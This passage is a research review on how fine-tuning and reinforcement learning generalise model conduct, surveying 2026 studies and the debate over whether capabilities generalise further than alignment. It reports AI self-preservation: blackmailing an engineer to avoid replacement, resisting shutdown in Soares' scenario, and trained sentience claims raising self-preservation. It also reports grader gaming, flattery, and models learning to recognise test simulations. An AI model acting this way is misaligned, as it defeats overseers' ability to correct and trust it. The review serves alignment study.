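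A trained forecaster reached 0.80, even though it had to predict results for stronger models and new datasets. An AI agent rates how consistently and how broadly the data push towards bad behaviour. A simple statistical formula then combines these ratings with how often the failure occurs in general and how often the model already showed it. The breadth rating had by far the most influence. When Chen and colleagues gave the same four numbers to GPT-5.6 Sol without the formula, it ranked the cases almost as well (0.785), but its probabilities were much less accurate.

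This is progress, but the researchers acknowledge its limits. They measured failures with multiple-choice questions, and every dataset had only 1,000 examples. When they used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from ordinary training data, models trained on the remaining data did better on the multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

Reading the training data may also fail to show what a model will learn from it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned model wrote sequences of numbers, and the researchers removed every sequence containing a number with bad associations. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned. Examining a model before training may help with prediction. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*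 that a model's internal activity on the test questions before narrow training could be used to predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards.

### Training that fits two behaviours

In the experiments described so far, fine-tuning taught the model to do something new. In 2026, a group of researchers asked what happens when training only reinforces what a model already does. They wanted to know whether a deceptive model could behave well throughout training and still behave badly in other situations, but most of their experiments used ordinary models and harmless habits.

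In one experiment, each question carried a tag naming the language for the answer. The researchers fine-tuned a model, usually a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, only on questions with an English tag, using English answers from another model. The policies "obey the tag" and "always answer in English" fit these data equally well. Although both models obeyed the tags before the fine-tuning, the trained model answered in English even when the tag asked for Spanish.

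The reverse experiment had a different outcome. After training only on questions with a Spanish tag, the model still answered in English when the tag asked for English. The researchers suggest that this could be because the model had seen much more English than Spanish in earlier training, but they find this explanation unsatisfying because they thought of it only after seeing the result.

Variety in the training tags helped in some cases. A model trained with English, French and German tags also followed a Spanish one, presumably because it could not answer correctly in training without using the tags. Training with tags for English, British English and Scottish English did not have this effect. Other differences are harder to explain. A model trained to mention plants on request kept mentioning plants when asked for animals, while a model trained to mention elephants readily switched to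 cats.

A commenter on the first version of this work suggested a more mundane explanation, that the model might ignore the Spanish tag because fine-tuning had made it worse at following instructions in general. Fine-tuning a model on its own answers had this effect in an earlier experiment elsewhere. If the same thing happened here, we would learn little from the result about how the model chooses between two policies.

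The researchers had required only that a trained model keep at least 90% of its original score on MMLU, where each answer is a single short choice. In response, they added the same requirement for olympiad problems and a test of following instructions, and their main conclusions held. Training on the model's own answers looked more effective at changing its behaviour elsewhere than it had under the original requirement, because it did less damage to other abilities. This answers much of the criticism, although a model could still lose almost a tenth of its score on each test and meet the requirements.

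One possible cause is the penalty that keeps parameters small. Suppose a model's output is $b + wf$, where $f$ is 0 for an English tag and 1 for a Spanish one. If $f$ is always 0 in training, changing $w$ has no effect on the error, so the penalty shrinks $w$ towards zero and the model comes to ignore the tag. This explanation fits language models poorly, because training leaves thousands of other abilities unused and the researchers did not see those disappear as quickly.

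They also considered whether the model adopts whichever policy lowers its loss, or whichever takes less work. The first idea cannot explain the change in models trained on their own answers, and nobody has a clear way to measure the second. They expected mentioning the alternative behaviour in the training prompts to make a change more likely, but it made little or no difference. They also expected larger models to be more resistant, but found the opposite. Their best guess is that no short general theory would explain when the change occurs.

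### Reinforcement learning that selects a policy

If researchers know which policies a model contains, they can sometimes predict very well which one training will bring out. The model that Barzdukas and colleagues trained to answer as either Alice or Bob is an example. They describe such a model as a mixture

$$\pi_w(y\mid x) = \sum_i w_i\,\pi_i(y\mid x)$$

in which each $\pi_i$ is a complete policy and the weight $w_i$ is how often the model uses it. Suppose that training can change only the weights, through scores $\eta_i$ with $w_i$ proportional to $e^{\eta_i}$. If policy $i$ earns an average reward of $r_i$ in training and the whole mixture earns $\bar{r}$, gradient ascent changes its score at the rate

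$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar{r})$$

Policies that earn less reward than the best one eventually disappear. If two policies tie for the best reward, the one with the larger weight grows faster, so any initial advantage increases. The equation does not include what the policies do outside training.

A larger experiment used questions with six labels, A to F, and 20 policies, one for each way of answering three labels and refusing the other three. Barzdukas and colleagues ran reinforcement learning only on questions labelled A, D and F. Accuracy on these labels rose steadily to about 60%, but accuracy on B, C and E fell to zero, which the training score did not show.

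The next experiment used questions labelled with years. Each of three policies answered questions up to a cutoff year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refused later ones. The first stage of training used examples of these policies in proportions of 80%, 15% and 5%, respectively. After reinforcement learning on questions labelled 2025, the model used the 2025 policy 81% of the time. The equation predicts this, because the 2026 policy would have earned the same reward but started with a smaller share. A further round on 2026 questions brought the 2026 policy to 96%. Each round fixed the failure it targeted, but accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at zero throughout.

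The effect does not depend on artificial labels. Barzdukas and colleagues found it again when the two kinds of questions came from different tests, and when the policies differed in whether they reasoned in English or Chinese. But they built the policies into the model themselves, and mostly used a model with only a billion parameters. In the main experiments, each policy's outputs included its name, which made the weights easy to measure. Nobody has a comparable list of policies for a commercial model, and such a model may not divide neatly into fixed policies.

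### How 24 traits affect one another

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test so far in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They chose 24 dispositions, such as cooperation, flattery, risk-taking and the desire for power. They tried to strengthen each one in a model and measured the side effects on the other 23, which they call spillover.

They used four methods. A system prompt could tell the model to show the trait, or eight examples in the prompt could demonstrate it. They could also fine-tune the model on 50 demonstrations, or use reinforcement learning with a reward for showing the trait. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, the base version of the same model, and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B, although not every method was available for every model. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100. The spillover from trait $A$ to trait $B$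 is

$$S(A\to B) = z_B(\text{after strengthening } A) - z_B(\text{before})$$

where $z_B$ is an average score on a scale that stretches differences near 0 and 100 and is standardised for each trait.

On average, the side effects were about a quarter as large as the intended effect, and some were worrying. Training models to claim that they are sentient raised their tendency towards self-preservation by an average of 1.10 units across the three models. Training for cooperation raised their willingness to help with harmful requests by 0.84 units.

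The researchers then compared ways of predicting the side effects of fine-tuning. A correlation of 1 would mean that a method ranked all the effects correctly.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with actual spillover |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt for the same trait on the same model | 0.58 |
| The average side effect of training on other traits | 0.58 |
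| Reinforcement learning for the same trait on the same model | 0.42 |
| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on neutral data | 0.34 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's own forecasts | 0.24 |
| The effect of $B$ on $A$, used to predict the effect of $A$ on $B$ | 0.18 |

The best method requires doing the same training on another model first, so it is more like a trial run than a theory. It could still be worthwhile if a small model can stand in for an expensive one. A correlation of 0.71 also accounts for only about half of the variation in the ranks. Some of the agreement between the three models probably comes from the data, because they learned from the same demonstrations, which contain cues about many traits besides the intended one. Hunter and colleagues say they cannot cleanly isolate the data's influence.

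Predicting from system prompts takes much less compute because it needs no training. But a forecast that ignores which trait the training targeted does equally well (third row of the table). That forecast relies on the change common to the different training runs, which Hunter and colleagues call drift. In Qwen3.5-9B, drift included more claims of sentience, fewer refusals of harmful requests and less care for the user. Across the 24 traits, it correlated at 0.88 with the difference between this model and its base version, which suggests that almost any fine-tuning may undo part of the developers' earlier work.

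Examples in the prompt predicted the side effects of fine-tuning well for the base model (0.67) but poorly for the standard version (0.16).

Claude Opus 5.5 could read the test questions and grading instructions before it made its forecasts, but not the results. The researchers asked it to reason from various theories, and in some runs from none. The correlations between its forecasts and the results ranged from about 0.21 to 0.35, and no theory clearly did better than using none. All of these figures come from one training run per combination of trait, method and model, so some of the apparent unpredictability may be chance.

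### Choosing a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) tries to explain this kind of generalisation. It proposes that a language model learns in pre-training to simulate many characters, because predicting text requires predicting the people who wrote it or appear in it. Later training brings out and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. On this view, a training answer that shows a trait is evidence about what sort of character is speaking, and the model changes other traits to match. The paper recommends reasoning about AI systems in partly human terms and adding good examples of AI characters to the training data.

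The account fits well with the experiments on insecure code and bird names. Someone who quietly gives a beginner dangerous code is probably malicious in other ways, and someone who uses only old bird names probably lives in an earlier era. The account also explains why the misalignment did not appear when the user had asked for the flaws, since a helpful teacher might write the same code.

The spillover results give it some further support. Hunter and colleagues used factor analysis, which groups traits that rise and fall together, and found much the same three groups in all three models. The first combined narcissism with power-seeking, risk-taking and flattery. In the second, agreeableness and care for the user rose as punitiveness and spite fell. The third contained honesty, cooperation and rule-based ethics. Correlations between traits in people also predicted spillover better than chance.

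But some of the changes did not match human patterns. Cooperative people tend to be agreeable, yet training for cooperation made the models less agreeable and more punitive. Training for honesty and humility reduced narcissism, as human psychology would predict, but training for narcissism left honesty and humility almost unchanged. If training simply selected a familiar type of person, training for narcissism should have reduced honesty and humility too.

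The training method also mattered more than one would expect from the account. When fine-tuning and reinforcement learning targeted the same trait in the same model, their side effects correlated at only 0.42, compared with 0.71 for fine-tuning across different models. Drift is also hard to reconcile with the account, because it occurs whichever character the data suggest.

A supporter of the persona account could plausibly reply that the methods provide different evidence about the character. Another AI model wrote most of the demonstrations, and its style may have suggested a certain kind of speaker, while in reinforcement learning the model produced its own text. But the account does not specify which character each method should bring out, so this reply explains a difference only after someone has measured it. Hunter and colleagues conclude that persona selection is "directionally correct"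 but far from complete. Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts were no better when they told it to use the persona account than when they gave it no theory.

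## Whether skills carry over more reliably than values

Many people who worry about advanced AI expect its skills to carry over to new situations better than its good conduct. In 2022 Soares claimed that capabilities generalise further than alignment, where alignment means that an AI pursues what its developers want. The difference matters because an AI that kept its skills but lost its values could do a great deal of harm, while one that lost both would mostly be useless.

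### Why skills might go further

Soares imagines a team that trains AIs in many games and simulations. The AIs learn to pursue objectives described in English, to let certain characters remove them from a game, and to answer moral questions correctly. The team concludes that alignment was easy. Then one of the AIs becomes good at things far outside its training, such as bioengineering, which Soares calls a "sharp left turn". It still avoids convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely, as it was trained to do, because accurate beliefs help with any goal, but it no longer accepts shutdown, because shutdown gets in the way of almost any goal.

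Soares argues that skills carry over more reliably because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and planning well. He compares these lessons to a well that learners slide into from different directions. He sees nothing similar that draws AIs towards using their skills for human purposes. His main evidence is human evolution and the invention of condoms, an example he used again when he criticised the term "misgeneralisation".

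The 2026 post from Goodfire AI argues for the same conclusion without relying on a sudden leap. It argues that training environments never work quite as developers imagine, because labels contain errors, code has bugs, and models find strategies that nobody considered. General skill survives such mistakes because it lowers almost any loss. If developers meant to train a model on weather records and accidentally gave it the Spanish Wikipedia, it would still learn a lot. Even a model that cheats its grader may have to become cleverer to do so. Values survive less reliably, because a model with humanlike empathy might spend some of its effort wondering whether it should be solving millions of calculus problems, and training would then favour a model with some stranger motive that kept it on task.

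The post next argues that the world corrects mistaken beliefs. Suppose that a quirk of the training data taught a model that logarithms nearly always start with a 2. The natural logarithm of 50 is 3.91, but the model writes 2.91. It may notice that $e^{2.91}$ is about 18, not 50. If it doesn't, and uses the number to model a suspension bridge in a storm, the results will look wrong. A model with the goal of keeping the bridge standing has a reason to track down the error and to ignore its first guess next time.

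Nothing except the trainers corrects mistaken values in this way. Suppose trainers try to teach a model to value kindness, but their graders also reward flattery, and the model comes to value making people dependent on it too. It may notice this desire, but it can judge it only by its other desires. It might drop the desire, drop kindness, or blend the two into something new, all without any error in reasoning. The model could want to have whatever values its trainers intended, but they would first have to instil that desire and make it stronger than the others.

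This contrast holds, but less sharply than the bridge example suggests. Real-world results can correct a belief only if someone acts on it and finds out what happened. An error in a bridge model shows up quickly, but a poor choice of research direction may go unnoticed for years. METR found AI models weak at that sort of judgement. People also correct bad conduct, because users complain and developers retrain the model. According to the post, this correction depends on people, so it stops if they stop watching or can no longer tell good conduct from bad.

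The post also describes a problem that can arise without any new situations. Graders may prefer agreeable answers to sincere ones. A truly aligned model probably wouldn't tell them everything they wanted to hear, so training selects against it from the start. This is not a failure of generalisation in any of the five senses. The flattering model does well on its training examples and on new samples from the same source, and the objective determines the flattery because the graders reward it. More varied training data would not help if the same graders scored it.

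### Why values might go further

Beren Millidge takes the opposite view in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). The post starts from a conjecture, made in passing in a paper on training with human feedback, that the model that grades answers usually generalises better than the model that writes them. The grader is often a small addition to a large language model, sometimes a single layer, and developers rarely put much effort into it. This suggests that judging is easier than acting, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one. Young children also know what they want, even in new situations, long before they are good at getting it.

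Millidge adds that language models learn about human values during pre-training, because people write about them all the time. A grader can also be cautious by assuming that any outcome it is unsure about is bad, and it will usually do fine. But an agent trying to achieve something difficult has to take some risks and choose the right ones.

Soares would accept much of this. He expected AIs to answer moral questions as well as any others, and said in advance that good answers would be weak evidence about alignment, since a model can know what people value and still pursue something else. Millidge's case is stronger as a claim about training. If a grader stays reliable in situations nobody anticipated, developers can use it to score the model's behaviour there, and the training objective then covers that behaviour.

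Training selects for high scores, including undeserved ones. If a grader greatly overrates one plan in 1,000, a model that proposes a single plan will rarely benefit. A model that compares 10,000 plans and picks the highest-scoring one will have about ten overrated plans to choose from. Millidge acknowledges that a model may find such errors if it optimises directly against a much weaker grader, and admits to not fully understanding how training instils values. Caution helps only if the grader can detect when its scores are unreliable, and the detectors that accepted most unfamiliar photographs show that this can't be assumed.

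The two sides also assume different amounts of supervision. Millidge assumes a grader that keeps working as the AI becomes more capable. Such a grader would correct bad values in roughly the way the failed bridge calculation corrects false beliefs. Soares and the Goodfire post describe an AI that learns and acts largely by itself, in situations where nobody can check it. Each side could therefore be right about the case it assumes, and which case describes future systems depends partly on how developers train and use them.

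### Judging both by the same standard

"Capabilities generalise further than alignment" can mean that skills carry over to more situations than values such as honesty or kindness do. It can also mean that developers who train for both will usually get the skills but often won't get the intended values in the first place. The argument about weather records and empathy supports only the second meaning.

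People also tend to judge skills and values by different standards. In the weather example, the model learned a different kind of knowledge from the one the developers wanted, but the post still counts this as a success for general skill because the model learned something. The post counts it as a failure when developers want kindness and get a mixture of kindness and flattery, although the model learned something in that case too.

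If we hold both skills and values to the lenient standard, that some stable pattern carries over, values do very well. The CoinRun agent kept heading right as reliably as it kept avoiding obstacles, and the models that learned to write insecure code behaved maliciously on subjects unrelated to code. If we hold both to the strict standard, that what the developers intended carries over, skills often fail as well, as the letter-string model's did on a new combination of operations.

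Some of the asymmetry between skills and values remains. An AI that lacks weather records it needs has a reason to look them up, while an AI with the wrong goals has no such reason to change those goals. But this applies only to skills the AI needs and failures it can see. The argument that many objectives reward general skill also holds, provided that developers want general skill. General skill is a broad target because many outcomes satisfy it, but a broadly decent AI would also be a broader target than an AI with a particular set of values.

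The remaining difference is that unintended values may be disastrous, while unintended skills are often useful. That is a good reason to worry more about values, but it doesn't show that training carries them over less reliably. A fair comparison would test one model's task performance and conduct in the same new situations and measure how far each fell short of what its developers intended. The main experiments of 2026 measured conduct but did not make this comparison.

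### Teaching the reasons

One proposal is to teach models why some conduct is right, in the hope that they will apply the reasons where no rule or example fits. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), using fictional scenarios that tempt an AI agent to act unethically. In one, the agent can blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, and the Claude 4 models sometimes did. The researchers mainly blame a gap in the models' safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations in which the model had no tools.

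They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it misbehaved in three such scenarios:

| Added training data | Size (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI resists similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises people who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

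The AI behaves well in all of these datasets. To get more ethical reasoning, the researchers added instructions about honesty and respect for rules when they generated the answers, then removed the instructions before training.

The advice data are the best evidence of generalisation because in those conversations a person has the dilemma and the AI only talks about it, whereas in the tests the AI itself has the tools and something to lose. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated assessment. Training on close imitations of the test had improved the test result without making the model better behaved in general. This leaves developers with the same problem but without the poor test results that would have alerted them to it.

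It is less clear that the reasons caused the improvement, because the better answers probably differed from the others in more than their reasons. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes the character the company wants Claude to have. Without this rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from more careful answers in general, and Kutasov and colleagues say they lack a full explanation for several of their results.

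A smaller experiment isolates the effect of reasons better. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model on documents explaining a set of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same statements of these preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The cheese data fitted both values, just as the points between 0 and 1 fitted both rules in the earlier example, so which value each copy learned depended on the documents.

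The researchers then used the same method on scenarios in which an AI agent learns that it may be replaced. Training on documents about the intended values and then fine-tuning on simple conversations cut misbehaviour from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither step alone reduced it nearly as much. Fine-tuning on conversations with written-out reasoning, but without the documents, left the rates at 48% and 14%. With much more fine-tuning data, however, this simpler method matched the two-step method on the second model.

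Li and colleagues also compared three versions of a specification with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one explained them, and one added detailed sub-rules until it was as long as the explained version. Explanations and sub-rules both improved conduct, but explanations did more to stop models from twisting a rule to justify harm. In one model, this fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with sub-rules. The result favours giving reasons, but it doesn't support the idea that detailed rules fail to generalise.

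Training on documents about good AIs does not always make a model behave better. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes an experiment with a model about the size of o4-mini. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well, another on the same number about AIs that choose badly, and a third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and similar tasks. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies differed as expected. On most conversational tests, the two trained on documents did about equally well. On tests of agents, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

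The documents in this experiment also explained why the AI rejected the alternative, so including reasons was not enough. One likely cause is that OpenAI deliberately left out safety training after the documents. Li and colleagues had found that documents alone had much less effect than documents followed by examples of good conduct. But Kutasov and colleagues cut blackmail from 65% to 19% with documents and stories, followed only by a small, general set of conversations. Their documents described Claude's intended character in detail, which may have mattered. Nobody has yet tested these differences one at a time.

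### Broadening the training

The other common proposal is to train good conduct in more kinds of situation. This can mean adding new kinds of decision, such as whether to accept correction, or putting familiar decisions in new surroundings. Similarly, a network learning to recognise forks needs examples with different numbers of prongs and on different tablecloths. Kutasov and colleagues varied the surroundings by adding more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools the model never needed to requests from their existing safety training. Although the requests themselves were unchanged, conduct in the blackmail scenarios and others like them improved slightly faster during training.

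For *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI wrote descriptions of 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, and had a language model generate difficult conversations about them in 12 fields. These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning data. A second model had the same amount of training on ordinary data alone.

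The first model did better on 44 of 53 other tests of conduct, which covered deception, health advice and cheating on code, among other things. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. When the researchers used only conversations about health, the model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health. When they left out conversations about health and science, it still improved on health.

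Jagadeesh and colleagues also found that the trained model was harder to push into bad conduct with hostile prompts but still responded to helpful ones. It also held up better after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, but they compared it there with a model that had had no reinforcement learning, so the benefit may not come from the traits.

In these results, the effects of narrow training in good conduct spread widely, as those of narrow training in bad conduct can. This fits badly with the idea that good conduct stays limited to the situations it was trained in. The results are easier to reconcile with the Goodfire post's claim that people have to supply every bit of alignment, since the researchers wrote the traits and scored answers against detailed criteria. But the post also suggests that the supervision has to be very precise, and conversations about health are an imprecise way to stop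 a model from cheating on code.

The results provide little evidence for or against Soares's prediction, because he expected conduct to improve on such tests until the sharp left turn. He admits that sceptics may therefore stay sceptical until it is too late, and calls this inconvenient. It is also a weakness of his argument, since good results cannot count against it. The tests are also incomplete. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) deliberately searched for failures in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* and found that leading models still misbehaved in new simulated scenarios.

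Broader training can never cover every situation, so some researchers want models to be cautious in unfamiliar ones, much as Millidge's grader would be. In one experiment, researchers told language-model agents that they could quit, and should do so if they couldn't rule out harm. Safety scores rose by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Getting a model to recognise an unfamiliar situation is harder than telling it to be cautious. In CoinRun, the best method was for an agent to ask for help when it had spent a long time on a level without finishing it, which worked better than using sophisticated detectors.

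### Plans that depend on generalisation

The researcher Leo Gao argues that many plans like these contain a "magic" step, in which good conduct somehow carries over to situations unlike any in training. In training with human feedback, for example, people can score only the answers they can check, and they hope the model will behave just as well where they can't. As a general test, Gao proposes that a good plan should avoid such a step, make a strong case that it needs less magic than its rivals, or test the step and understand it deeply.

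The principle allows a step that researchers have tested and understood, so it can permit useful neural networks even though they all rely on generalisation of some kind. One reply in the same discussion was that forecasts of AI's capabilities often depend on a magic step too. That seems right, so people who are confident that skills will carry over need to explain why, just as people who are confident about values do.

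The advice experiment passes half of Gao's test, because Kutasov and colleagues measured conduct in situations unlike the training data but can't fully explain why it improved. OpenAI's experiment with documents shows why measuring matters, because anyone who looked only at the questions closest to the training data would have wrongly expected the effect to carry over to agents. Soares worries about the step to an AI that could really escape correction. Researchers can't test that step safely and can only simulate it, and OpenAI warns that training of this kind might make models better at recognising such simulations without making them better aligned.
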